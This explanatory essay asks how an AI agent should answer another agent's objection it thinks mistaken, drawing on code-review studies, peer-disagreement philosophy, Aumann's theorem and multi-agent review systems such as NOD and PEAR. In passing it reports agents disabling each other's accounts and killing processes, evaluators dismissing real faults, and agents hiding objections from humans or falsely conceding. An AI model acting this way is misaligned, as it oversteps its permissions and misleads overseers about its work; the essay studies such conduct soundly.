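# How an AI agent should respond when another agent objects to its work and it believes the objection is wrong

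## An objection from another agent and the possible replies

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a program that runs tests. Agents now write software, reports and financial analyses, and other agents increasingly check the results. A checking agent can find real faults, but it can also object to correct work. The agent that did the work must then decide how to answer an objection it believes is wrong.

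The clearest example is software, where programmers already had a procedure for checking one another's work. In code review, a programmer submits a proposed change (a "pull request" on GitHub) and someone else comments on it before it joins the main code. The purpose, according to Google's *How to handle reviewer comments*, is to maintain the quality of the code and the products. AI products can now both write and review changes. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public records from January 2024 to April 2026 for the signatures such products leave, and identified about 2.8 million pull requests written by agents. An AI product had reviewed at least 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The number reviewed this way rose from under a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third. Humans may have reviewed some of the same changes,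 but in the popular repositories that *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers, agents wrote 71.58% of the 39,122 review comments on agent-written pull requests. In those repositories, 61.38% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review.

AI reviewers are often wrong, or at least unpersuasive. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews by the tool CodeRabbit, most often because the reported problem was a false alarm.

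### How one agent comes to review another

The author agent is the agent whose work is in question. A critic is an agent that reviews another agent's work and reports faults. An objection is a critic's statement that the work is wrong or should not go ahead. The critic can have one of several relationships to the author agent.

Sometimes the two agents are equals. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which several copies of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, work together and message each other. In one of its sample prompts, five copies investigate a software fault, each with its own theory, and try to disprove one another's theories. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security holes and reviewed each other's findings, while a separate arbiter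 agent made the final decision on whether each finding was new and valid.

Other critics are assigned to review. An engineering post from Anthropic describes a system in which a generator agent builds an application and an evaluator agent clicks through it as a user would, then grades it on several criteria. If the score on any criterion is below the threshold, the work fails and goes back to the generator. The engineer separated the roles because agents tend to praise their own output, and found it far easier to make a standalone evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of itself. Even so, early evaluators found real problems, persuaded themselves to dismiss them and approved the work. The two agents also agreed beforehand on what would count as finished, which ought to prevent some disputes. A company can also leave final approval to people. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review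 to Claude Code* (2026) introduced a team of reviewing agents that comments on nearly every pull request at the company but cannot approve one.

An orchestrator assigns work to other agents and collects their results, and a subagent works on a task from an orchestrator. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a system in which a root agent creates subagents, sends them further work, can interrupt them, and combines their results into one answer. If the root agent rejects a subagent's result, the objection comes from the party that set the task. This raises the question of who counts as the subagent's principal, meaning a party that an agent acts for and whose instructions it should give weight to.

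### A disputed patch

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to speed up the function that updates customers' account balances. The agent writes a patch, which passes its tests. Another agent then objects that two processes can write to the same record at once.

If the critic is right, the fault is serious. If the balance is 100 and two payments arrive together, both processes may read 100. One adds 10 and writes 110, then the other adds 20 and writes 120. The balance should be 130, but the first payment has been lost. Programmers call this a race condition and usually prevent it with a lock, which a process must hold before it touches the record and which only one process can hold at a time. Claude Code's agent teams face the same problem and use a file lock to stop two teammates from claiming the same task at once.

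The author agent thinks the objection is wrong. The patched function takes no lock, but the function that calls it does, so the process already holds the lock when the patched code runs. Nobody showed the critic the calling function, so its objection is reasonable. It could also still be correct, because another part of the program might call the patched function without taking the lock first. Tests that run one process at a time would pass whether or not the objection is correct.

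### Checking, asking and replying

Before it commits to a reply, the author agent can check the claim by finding every place in the program that calls the patched function and seeing whether each takes the lock, or by writing a test that starts two processes together. It can also ask the critic which two calls would collide, and in what order.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) gives a rule for choosing between these steps. Before reading any feedback, the agent writes down its main claims, the evidence for each, and its confidence in each on a scale from 0 to 1. If its confidence in the challenged claim is at least 0.5 and the complaint is vague, it keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, it runs a check and changes the work only if the check finds an error. If its confidence is below 0.5, it fixes the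 work right away when the complaint is specific and asks a clarifying question when it is vague. Under this rule, the agent that wrote the balance patch would check the callers, because the critic named a specific fault. Bui's critics were simulated users, so applying the rule to a dispute between agents is an extrapolation, though the rule doesn't depend on the critic being human.

Human authors are also more likely to act on concrete objections. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of 54,791 review comments by agents, found that an inline code suggestion was the strongest predictor that developers would resolve a comment. This is evidence about what people act on, but a precise comment can still be wrong.

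Suppose the author agent has checked, still thinks the patch is sound, and the critic has not withdrawn. It has three replies left.

The author agent can defer by making the requested change even though it still thinks its original work was right. Here it would add a lock inside the patched function. Some review procedures require the author agent to defer. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), three reviewers examine a change without seeing each other's reports, and a "meta-reviewer" agent weighs the reports and accepts or rejects the change. After a rejection, the author agent must apply the suggested changes. The procedure lasts at most two rounds and doesn't let the author agent reply to the reviews.

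The author agent can rebut the objection by keeping its work and answering with reasons or evidence. It would point the critic to the line where the calling function takes the lock, and attach the search showing that no other caller exists. Many developers already ask their coding agents to respond this way. *receiving-code-review*, a set of instructions published by obra that developers load into their coding agents, tells the agent to check an outside reviewer's suggestion against the code, consider whether the reviewer understands the full context, and push back with technical reasons if the suggestion seems wrong. Its registry page on skills.sh lists about 235,600 installations.

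Escalating means openly referring the dispute to a human with authority over the task, with the objection attached. Human teams do something similar, though they usually try other things first. Tidyverse's *Handling pushback*, a guide for developers of a family of statistical software packages, asks the author and reviewer to seek consensus, and to bring in a third colleague or the wider team if they can't reach it. An author agent that asks a human to approve the patch without mentioning the objection is evading the critic rather than escalating. Evasion can also be cruder. When Anthropic gave three agents contradictory instructions for the same program, agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts to kill each other's processes.

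Working rules tend to combine these replies. Anthropic's guide to running Claude Code in the cloud describes how an agent handles comments on a pull request it is watching. The agent makes a fix if it is confident in the fix and the fix does not conflict with earlier instructions. It asks the user if a comment is ambiguous or involves something architecturally significant. If no change is needed, it notes this in its session and moves on. None of these rules fits the disputed patch well, because the comment is clear and the author agent is confident that it is mistaken. The last rule is the closest match, but following it could leave the critic without an answer.

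### Four outcomes and two kinds of error

Whatever the author agent replies, the work was either sound or faulty before the objection and is either changed or unchanged afterwards.

| | Work kept | Work changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Work was sound** (objection mistaken) | Correctly kept | False reversal, if the change breaks it |
| **Work was faulty** (objection valid) | Missed correction | Successful correction, if the change repairs it |

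A false reversal is sound work made wrong because the agent accepted a mistaken objection. Adding the second lock could cause one. With some kinds of lock, a process that tries to take a lock it already holds will wait forever, and the program hangs. With a kind that lets a process retake a lock it holds, the extra lock only wastes a little time, and Bui would count the change as an unnecessary edit. A missed correction is a real fault left in place because the agent rejected a valid objection. For example, the author agent might point to one caller that takes the lock but overlook another that does not, and payments go missing. Escalation has no separate column because the human also either keeps the work or changes it, after some delay.

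Either error rate can mislead when quoted alone. An agent that ignores all criticism never makes a false reversal, and it never corrects anything either. Bui therefore scores the two together:

balanced accuracy = ((1 − p_FR) + p_SC) / 2

Here p_FR is the share of mistaken objections that end in a false reversal, and p_SC is the share of valid objections that end in a successful correction. The agent that ignores every objection scores (1 + 0) / 2, or 0.5. An agent that always gives in, breaking sound work when the objection is mistaken and repairing faulty work when it is valid, also scores 0.5, or (0 + 1) / 2. Telling a model to be stubborn mostly moves it from giving in towards ignoring objections. In Bui's tests on exam questions, more insistent prompts reduced false reversals only by making the models reject more valid hints.

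Balanced accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad and mistaken objections as exactly as common as valid ones. Bui also gives a cost formula that drops the first assumption, and it is easy to drop the second as well. Let m be the share of objections that are mistaken, c_break the cost of a false reversal and c_miss the cost of a missed correction. The expected cost per objection is then

m × c_break × p_FR + (1 − m) × c_miss × (1 − p_SC)

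Ignoring every objection causes an average harm of (1 − m) × c_miss, and giving in to every one causes m × c_break. If the two errors are equally harmful, giving in is the better of these two crude policies whenever more than half of objections are valid. In the case of the patch, a missed correction is probably worse, because a program that hangs is likely to attract attention the first time it runs, while a lost payment may go unnoticed for months. If a missed correction is ten times as harmful, giving in remains the better policy until about 91% of objections are mistaken.

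Groups of agents make the same two errors. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. If the majority answer is correct in the first round but wrong in the last, the change is called a collapse. A change from a wrong majority answer to a correct one is called a group correction.

### How an agent critic differs from a user

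Much of the research on how AI models respond to criticism uses real or simulated users as the critics. It mainly examines sycophancy, which is agreeing with another party at the expense of accuracy. An agent may well be sycophantic towards other agents too, but the results do not necessarily apply there, because another agent differs from a user in ways that affect how much weight its objection deserves.

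The critic may be a copy of the author agent's own model. Subagents in OpenAI's system share the root agent's model, and a Claude Code teammate runs on its lead's model unless someone specifies another. Copies tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their first line of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A copy's approval is therefore weak evidence that work is sound, since the copy would probably have made the same mistake. An objection from a copy is harder to interpret, but it probably comes from a difference in what the two agents have been told or have looked at, so comparing that material is a sensible place to start. How often critics and authors share a model is unknown. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that about five in six of the AI-reviewed pull requests were reviewed by the product that wrote them, but one product can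 run several models and two products can run the same one.

Two agents can easily end up with different information about the same task. A Claude Code teammate does not receive the lead agent's conversation history. OpenAI's sample program for reviewing a pull request gives the agents only the "diff" (the list of changed lines), which may well omit a lock in a calling function that was not changed. A user usually knows better than the agent what the user wants, but a critic may know less about the task than the author agent does. Letting the agents talk does not reliably solve this problem. When Anthropic split the facts needed for a decision among groups of four agents, groups running its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running its other models managed 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

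The critic may also have no authority over the work. A user, as a principal, can end many disagreements by changing the request, but a peer agent cannot. Claude Code marks a message from another agent as coming from another session, so that it cannot be taken as the user's consent. An orchestrator's authority is less clear, because it set the task.

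## The case for deferring to the objection

An author agent that believes an objection is wrong may itself be mistaken. Philosophers have studied the human form of this problem as "peer disagreement". An epistemic peer is someone who has the same evidence as you on a question and is equally good at judging it.

### Two answers to one restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, asks you to imagine that you are one of five friends splitting a restaurant bill equally, with a 20% tip. You work out in your head that each share is $43, but one of the others gets $45. The two of you have done this many times, and when you disagreed, you were each right about equally often. Neither of you is tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks you should now give the two figures roughly equal credence. Philosophers call this position conciliationism, the view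 that a peer's disagreement should move you substantially towards the peer's view.

Christensen argues that your having calculated $43 is no reason to conclude that your friend made the mistake. Before the bill arrived, you would have agreed that if the two of you disagreed, each was equally likely to be wrong. You also knew then that you would find your own calculation convincing, so finding it convincing now gives you no new evidence about who made the mistake.

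In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), Christensen turned this into a principle called Independence, under which you should assess the other person's opinion "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind" your initial belief. An author agent breaks this rule if it reasons that the critic is wrong, and can be ignored, because the patch is safe.

Independence still lets you discount a peer on other grounds. If your friend had announced $450 each, more than the whole bill, you could keep your answer, because comparing a share with the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and your friend has evidently not done it. Strong confidence alone is not enough to discount a peer. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets, where finding the winner means adding three long numbers. You add the numbers on your friend's ticket and find that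 it lost, but your friend adds them and finds that it won. You began almost certain that the ticket would lose, but you should now be much less sure, because both answers rest on the same kind of sum.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what would happen if you could favour your own judgement. Two friends judge a long series of horse races without learning the results. Suppose one of them is entitled to be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, that person would expect to have been right in about 70, and would conclude that the friend is the worse judge without having seen any results. Elga finds this absurd and infers that a peer's judgement should count for exactly as much as your own. An author agent that keeps notes on its critics between tasks risks the same mistake. If it records "critic wrong"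 every time it disagrees, the notes will soon seem to justify ignoring the critic. It needs test results or other outside evidence to assess the critic's reliability.

Elga calls this the equal weight view, and its full statement also covers critics who are better or worse than the author:

P_after(I am right) = P_before(I would be right | we disagree, C)

"Before" means setting aside your own reasoning on the disputed point, and C is whatever you have learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose your friend can't think clearly in the heat, and you expected them to be wrong in 80% of your hot-day disagreements. When you disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that you are right. For the balance patch, C would include the fact that the critic never saw the calling function.

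These arguments are about what the agent should believe, but deferring is an action. An author agent that gives a peer critic's judgment the same weight as its own ends up about 50% confident that its patch is correct, which is not enough doubt to accept the objection. But few engineers would ship a patch with an even chance of losing payments. If the requested lock is harmless when it isn't needed, the agent should add it.

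### Aumann's theorem and its conditions

A theorem from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) seems to strengthen the case for deferring. Suppose two people have the same prior, meaning that they assign the same probabilities before either learns anything specific to the question at hand. They then receive different information, and each forms a posterior, the probability of some event given that information. Aumann proved that if their posteriors are common knowledge, the posteriors are equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, since both must know the posteriors, each must know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

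To prove this, let P be the smallest set of situations that the two people commonly know to contain the true one. Person 1's information divides P into cells. Person 1's posterior is common knowledge, so it must be the same number, q₁, in every cell. The probability of the event given P is a weighted average of the posteriors in these cells, so it is also q₁. The same steps with person 2's cells show that this probability is q₂. Since the two people share a prior, q₁ = q₂.

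Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Each person privately sees one toss, and one toss lands heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. But if neither knows how many tosses the other saw, they can infer much less from the same two numbers, because three heads in four tosses would also give 2/3.

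If an author agent and a critic have exchanged views fully and still disagree, at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed, and the failure may lie in the author's reasoning. But the theorem doesn't establish which of them should change its view, and several of its conditions are doubtful for agents.

Two copies of one model with the same instructions may come close to sharing a prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a common prior as too much to expect between AIs and the humans they work with, and agents built on different models may not share one either. Even two agents with a common prior can take a long time to agree. The same paper cites a proof by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that they need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Agreement to within 0.1 nine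 times out of ten would take on the order of 1,000 messages, while review procedures often stop after two or three rounds.

Common knowledge of opinions is also unlikely when critics send only verdicts. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which verdicts leave out the information that matters. Alice and Bob hold different clues about whether an action is right. In one case, Alice starts with a probability of 0.70 that it is. Bob's unfavourable clue lowers the probability to 0.55, which lets Alice use another clue of her own to lower it to 0.45. If they exchange these numbers, they correctly settle on no. If they exchange only yes or no, both say yes, and Alice learns nothing from Bob's answer because he would also have said yes with a favourable clue. In this version of the problem, they end up agreeing on the wrong action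 a quarter of the time.

Exchanging probabilities helps only if the numbers are calibrated, so that claims made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. When Shi and colleagues had language models solve mazes together, the models' stated probabilities were often no more useful than verdicts alone until a separate step corrected the numbers.

The proof also assumes that both parties reason well and know this about each other. Aumann suggested that people who respect one another may still disagree because each suspects the other of systematic bias. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Lederman, 2014) identifies further unstated assumptions, including common knowledge that both parties update only on true information. An agent that has misread a tool's output breaks that condition. So a lasting disagreement between agents may show only that they started from different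 assumptions or communicated badly, and the theorem adds little to the argument from peer disagreement.

### Why a designer might make rejection binding

The first practical reason to defer is that self-review is weak. Christensen points out that a friend's reaction to the evidence can serve as a check on yours, but your own reaction can't check itself. The evidence on agents is mixed. Anthropic's engineer used a separate evaluator because agents praised their own work, but self-review helped in some of the tests in *No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The study had six models audit each of their own proposed actions in simulated customer-service tasks. Five of the six completed fewer retail tasks than without the audit, but all six completed more airline tasks.

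A needless change also often does little harm. Programmers can undo an edit to a file under version control, and pausing a refund to check it again delays the customer by a few moments. Reversing a payment that has gone to the wrong account is much harder. The strength of this argument depends on how the harm from making a needless change compares with the harm from ignoring a correct objection.

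The strongest practical argument for deferring is that the errors most in need of a second opinion are the ones the author agent is sure about. If the agent may overrule the critic whenever it feels confident, the review binds it only when it already has doubts, and its confident errors all go through. A designer who wants to prevent this has to give the final decision to someone other than the author agent.

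### The NOD architecture

Yang and colleagues built a three-agent system of this kind for customer service. The Navigator keeps a structured record of what the customer wants, which constraints apply and what information is missing. The Operator talks to the customer and proposes actions. The Director reviews only "critical actions", which are tool calls that change something outside the conversation, such as cancelling an order or rebooking a flight.

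The Director can return PASS, REVISE or ABORT. PASS lets the action go ahead. REVISE blocks it and returns the task to the Navigator, which updates the record before the Operator proposes again. ABORT stops an action that the Director still considers unsafe after revision. The Operator's instructions include no way to contest these decisions.

The tests used the retail and airline tasks of τ²-Bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. Six open-weight models took turns as Navigator and Operator, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a stronger model, was the Director. With every model in both domains, the full system completed more tasks than a single agent. The largest gain was in retail, where the share of tasks completed rose from 38.0% to 61.7%.

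The Director accounted for only part of this. Yang and colleagues tested the components separately on four Qwen3 models, and the table averages those results. "Precision" is the share of executed critical actions that were correct.

| Set-up | Retail tasks completed | Retail precision | Airline tasks completed | Airline precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 41.2% | 77.4% | 35.2% | 82.0% |
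| Navigator and Operator, no Director | 50.0% | 78.1% | 39.3% | 82.5% |
| Director on the same model as the others | 48.8% | 78.8% | 39.8% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Director, REVISE only | 55.2% | 79.8% | 46.5% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Director, REVISE and ABORT | 53.4% | 87.4% | 43.7% | 91.5% |

Keeping an explicit record accounts for most of the full system's gain in completed retail tasks and about half of its gain in completed airline tasks. A Director running on the Operator's own model added almost nothing to completion, though it prevented some wrong actions in the airline tasks. The stronger Director helped both to complete tasks and to prevent wrong actions.

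Yang and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.1 would help just as much without the power to reject anything. They had it rebuild the record at the same points and let the Operator continue. Completion was then 52.9% in retail and 39.2% in airline. So in the airline tasks, the whole gain in completion from the stronger model depended on its telling the other agents that they had gone wrong. In retail, somewhat more than half of the gain came without any rejection.

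Binding review also had drawbacks. The full system took about 13% more turns than a single agent in retail and about 24% more in airline. Allowing the Director to abort made the executed actions more accurate but left more tasks unfinished. Stricter instructions had a similar effect. With one of the Qwen3 models, switching from a lenient Director to a strict one raised retail precision from 83.4% to 87.7% but lowered completion from 50.9% to 45.3%.

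These results come from agents doing a job, so they are closer to the case of the disputed patch than most research on criticism. But Yang and colleagues measured completed tasks and correct actions without separating cases where the Operator thought the Director was right from cases where it thought the Director was wrong. The results support binding review as a policy, but they don't show that deferring is right in the particular cases where the author agent disagrees.

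### What deference requires of the critic

The peer argument applies only if the critic is about as good a judge as the author, and binding review seems to need at least that. For comparison, Yang and colleagues also ran a pipeline in which a solver proposed actions and a critic approved or rejected them. After a rejection, the solver had to correct its reasoning and propose something new, and it was told not to hand the customer to a human merely because the critic had objected. Each of the six models played all the roles. On average, this pipeline completed 38.8% of retail tasks, against 40.7% for a single agent, and 37.7% of airline tasks, against 34.2%. Deferring to a critic no better than the author gained little. It therefore matters a great deal how often AI critics are wrong and how often they share the author's errors.

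Even a strong critic can catch errors only in what it reviews. In NOD, the Director checks the Operator's tool calls but not its ordinary messages. In one run, a customer was owed a $26.48 refund to a gift card with $17.00 on it. The Operator told the customer that the card's balance was too small to take the refund, which was wrong because a refund adds to the balance. The system made the Operator confirm where the money should go, but the Operator repeated the mistake in its closing message.

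The critic of the balance patch has a different weakness. It lacks evidence that the author agent has. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain without knowing that you have been seeding the clouds. Elga says that if you trust the forecaster's judgement, you should adopt the probability the forecaster would give after hearing about the seeding, rather than the 5%. The author agent can find out what its critic would think by sending it the calling function and asking whether the objection stands. If the critic still objects after looking at the function, missing information no longer explains the disagreement, and the author agent has lost its best independent reason for discounting the critic.

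Deferring can also break sound work. The second lock, for example, might make the program hang. A conciliationist can accept this, because being 50% confident that the objection is right doesn't commit an agent to the exact edit the critic requested. The author agent could instead address the objection with a lock that a process can take again while already holding it.

*More Hope for Conciliationism* says that conciliationism has had a largely negative reception since the early papers. The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that it requires someone who read the evidence correctly to change their view as much as someone who misread it. Christensen replies that a peer's dissent is only one piece of evidence, and that the person who misread the rest still has other reasons to change their view. The person who was right is still rational, because they responded properly to evidence that happened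 to be misleading. That is a good defence of the agent's reasoning, but an agent that defers to a mistaken objection can still break a working patch.

Elga rejects another common complaint, that conciliationists would have to give up every view that a clever friend disputes. He argues that we can recognise a peer only when we can judge the person's ability separately from the dispute. This is easy for multiplication, where a track record exists. It is much harder for abortion, because two people who disagree about it usually disagree about many related questions too, which gives each grounds to doubt the other's judgement. Disputes between agents vary in the same way. An agent can score a critic's record on narrow questions, such as whether every caller takes the lock. Judging the critic separately is harder when they disagree about whether a module is well designed, because the answer depends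 on other judgements on which the two agents may also differ.

The pressure to defer is therefore greatest in narrow factual disputes, but a test can most often settle those. In the restaurant example, it is sensible to use a calculator. The argument for deferring applies fully when the author agent can't run the test, or when a competent critic has seen the result and still objects.

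## The case for arguing back

Suppose the author agent of the balance patch has searched the program, found that the only caller takes the lock, and sent this result to the critic, which still objects. If the two agents are peers, then on the equal weight view the author agent should be only about 50% confident that it is right, however strong the evidence from the search is. Thomas Kelly thinks this gives the evidence itself too little weight, and has defended two versions of the alternative.

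### What the evidence still supports

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argued that once you have examined the evidence thoroughly, a peer's disagreement is not in itself a good reason to change your mind. Whoever has read the evidence correctly may keep their view, and the other should revise theirs. Philosophers call this the right-reasons view.

Conciliationists say that peers are in symmetrical positions, so neither may favour their own answer. Kelly replies that they are symmetrical only in general ability. One of them has handled the evidence worse on this occasion, which matters to whose answer to trust. Two chess players of equal skill don't always draw, and in the same way you can think a peer has made a mistake this time without thinking yourself the better judge.

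Kelly also argues that the number of people who hold a view adds nothing to the reasons for it. Experts might be evenly split on a philosophical puzzle in our world, while in another world with the same arguments, they all by chance find the same side convincing. Kelly doubts that a student who has studied all the arguments should reach a different conclusion in that other world. By the same logic, an author agent should take a possible race condition as seriously when it thinks of the problem itself as when a critic raises it. Critics are still useful, because people tend to neglect the case for a view that nobody around them holds.

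Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, softened this position. Suppose a mathematician finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to colleagues one at a time, and each independently and mistakenly declares it unsound. It would be unreasonable for the mathematician to remain practically certain. The first colleague's verdict must therefore have counted for something, because otherwise the mathematician could have ignored every later one too. Still, a valid proof is very strong evidence, and one colleague's failure to appreciate it doesn't cancel it.

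Kelly calls the revised position the total evidence view. On this view, what you should believe after a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and how you and your peer each read it. Suppose two peers assign a claim probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the evidence supports 0.2. Both should end up at 0.5 on the equal weight view and at 0.2 on the right-reasons view. On the total evidence view, both should end up between those two values, and closer to 0.2 the stronger the original evidence is.

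Kelly thinks the equal weight view goes wrong even when peers nearly agree. If the evidence supports only 0.3 confidence in a claim, but two peers misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9, the equal weight view counts their average, 0.8, as the reasonable answer.

On the total evidence view, a large number of dissenters can outweigh the original evidence, but only if they reached their opinions independently. If two people are certain to respond to the evidence in the same way, their agreement is only one piece of evidence, a point Kelly credits to the philosopher Hartry Field. Objections to the patch from three copies of one model may therefore deserve little more weight than a single objection.

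### Being right without being able to tell

Conciliationists reply that an agent can't use the fact that it is right unless it has some indication that it is right. In *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, Cohen argues from the principle, which Kelly accepts, that how far you should revise your view depends only on what your evidence supports. When two peers have read the same evidence differently, nothing in that evidence shows which of them made the mistake, so the peer who was right has no more basis for standing firm than the other. Cohen adds that if you could dismiss a peer by going through your own reasoning again, you could dismiss any number of peers, and experts too, in the same way.

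Cohen quotes Kelly's reply that people can sometimes recognise what their evidence supports without further evidence about who judged it well. Cohen objects that evidence for a claim is not evidence about what it is reasonable to believe given that evidence. Kelly grants that bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning, but denies that this makes the two equally justified.

Kelly may well be right about justification, but his view makes a poor instruction for an agent. Any confident agent, including an overconfident one, could follow "keep the work if you have read the evidence correctly" and keep its work. The same problem limits his answer to Elga, who warned that people who favour their own judgement will wrongly conclude that their peers are unreliable. Kelly replies that the total evidence view gives your own opinion no fixed extra weight, and that if your friend keeps misjudging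 the evidence, you can reasonably learn this from your disagreements. But he admits that a dogmatic person would find it hard to tell a friend's misjudgement from their own failure to appreciate the friend's arguments.

An author agent can partly escape this difficulty by giving the critic evidence it can check. The claim "I am sure there is only one caller" depends on the author agent's judgement. The output of a search for callers depends on it much less, and the critic can rerun the search. The author agent can therefore show that it is right, with a good chance that the critic will catch the mistake if it is wrong.

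### Facts that only the author agent has

The philosophers mostly argue about people who share all their evidence, but agents often have different evidence. Cohen calls it uncontroversial that someone who lacks important evidence should defer to someone who has it. If you have spent a lot of time in Calcutta in May and I haven't, I should accept your account of the weather there. By this rule, the critic of the patch should have deferred to the author agent about the calling function, but it could hardly do so until the author agent told it about the function.

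If the author agent silently adds the second lock, nobody else learns that the caller already holds one. A later agent might see the new lock, decide that the caller's lock is redundant and remove it. If the caller's lock also protected the payment log, two processes could then corrupt the log. Sharing what the author agent knew would have prevented this. Groups of agents already tend to miss facts that only one member holds, and an author agent that gives in silently makes this worse.

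Kelly compares another person's opinion to a driver's age, which insurers use because they can't observe how recklessly a particular teenager drives. If they could, they would no longer need the age. Similarly, an opinion can stand in for evidence you haven't seen, but may add little once you have seen it. A rebuttal lets the critic judge the calling function for itself instead of relying only on the author agent's claim that the patch is safe.

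The critic may have information that the author agent lacks, so both agents can learn from arguing back. Kelly notes that a long tradition, including John Stuart Mill, holds that disagreement now tends to produce better evidence later. Here the mistaken objection prompted the author agent to search for callers, and the result will be useful to anyone who changes the function again.

### Giving way while still disagreeing

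Deferring can also be dishonest. If an author agent believes its patch was safe but replies "Good catch, fixed", it tells the critic and later readers of the thread that it now agrees. Anyone counting the race conditions found in review will include one that the author agent believes never existed. The critic will also appear more reliable than the author agent thinks it is, so the next author agent may trust it too much.

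The arguments from honesty and private information rule out giving in without saying that it still disagrees, but they don't show that the author agent must keep its work. It could add the lock and write, "I have made this change because you asked for it. I still think it is unnecessary, because the caller already holds the lock." That reply is honest and passes on the information. The case for keeping the work depends on how strong the author agent's evidence is and how much harm a needless change could do.

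Explaining before making the change is still usually better, because the critic may then withdraw the objection and nobody needs to add the second lock.

### What separates a rebuttal from stubbornness

An agent that rebuts an objection keeps its work and replies to the critic, as a stubborn agent would. Unlike a stubborn agent, it answers each demand, cites evidence that the critic can check, says what would change its mind, and stops after a stated number of exchanges.

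*Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check the first of these. It studies a system in which one agent proposes biological explanations for unexpected experimental findings and a critic agent challenges them. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another model split the critiques into 332 demands and labelled the proposer's response to each.

| Label | What the reply does with the demand | Share |
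|---|---|---|
| Conceded | Withdraws, corrects or weakens the claim | 61% |
| Answered | Meets the demand directly, with a reason, evidence or a stated ground for refusing it | 27% |
| Partial | Engages with the demand but leaves part of it unmet | 9% |
| Dropped | Never takes the demand up | 3% |

The proposer rarely ignored the critic, but it conceded more than twice as often as it argued back. Byun and colleagues told the labelling model not to consider who was right, and nobody yet knows which biological explanations are true, so the figures can't show how many concessions were mistakes. They also don't distinguish cases where the proposer changed its mind from cases where it deferred while still disagreeing.

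A second experiment gives some reason to worry about these concessions. Byun and colleagues took fixed sets of opening hypotheses and reran the rest of the process with no critique, with one round and with up to five, repeating each version five times. Without critique, the reruns all ended with the same explanations. With one round, between 58% and 76% of the matched hypotheses differed from one rerun to the next. If critique were steering the proposer towards a single correct explanation, the reruns should have stayed close together. The variation is what we would expect if the proposer gave in to whatever objection it received, though critique may also have led it to several good explanations.

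The same experiment supports a limit on the number of exchanges. Byun and colleagues measured how much the explanations differed between versions, beyond the variation between reruns of the same version. One round of critique added 34.5 percentage points of difference, while four more rounds added only 1.3. In this system, at least, nearly all the measurable effect of arguing came in the first round. A limit also prevents the more persistent agent from winning by default. Reaching the limit doesn't settle the dispute in the author agent's favour, so the author agent should say what will happen if the two still disagree.

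Checkable evidence keeps the author agent from just relying on the reasoning the critic disputes. Saying what would change its mind is a further safeguard. It gives the critic something specific to look for, and if the author agent can't think of anything that would change its mind, it probably isn't weighing the objection.

### Accepting or rejecting each critique

*PEAR* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate method in which agents must accept or reject every critique they receive. Five agents answered quiz questions, each giving its reasoning and a confidence score from 1 to 5. In each of five rounds, every agent received critiques from two others. It then updated its answer and marked each critique ACCEPT or REJECT, with a one-sentence reason. Its instructions were to accept a critique only if the correction was logically sound, and to disregard majority pressure.

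PEAR also changes who criticises whom in each round. A program called the router scores the possible arrangements with the formula

score = 0.4 × T − 0.7 × I − 0.7 × L

T is the share of critiques that go from a confident agent to a less confident one with a different answer. I is the average past influence of the critics, and L is a penalty for using critics with low confidence. The router picks an arrangement at random, favouring those with high scores. After each round, it sets each critic's influence to the average of its previous influence and the share of its latest critiques that recipients accepted. A persuasive agent is therefore likely to get fewer chances to criticise in later rounds, which is meant to stop one agent from dominating when it is wrong.

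PEAR was the most accurate method in all 24 combinations of six models and four question sets. Its lead over the best fixed arrangement ranges from 1.5 to 7 percentage points in the results table and averages about 4, although the paper's text gives an average of 5.1. The closest equivalent here to a false reversal is an agent switching from a correct answer to a wrong one. On the four open-weight models, this happened in 9.6% of updates under PEAR, compared with 11.1% to 12.7% under the fixed arrangements.

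Feng and colleagues credit the improvement to the routing. They also report acceptance rates for the rival debate methods, and they did not test the accept-or-reject step by itself. Their results show that agents can give a verdict on every critique, but not that doing so makes them more accurate. PEAR's 60.6% acceptance rate is not the rate at which agents conceded an objection, because some critiques only confirmed that an answer was right.

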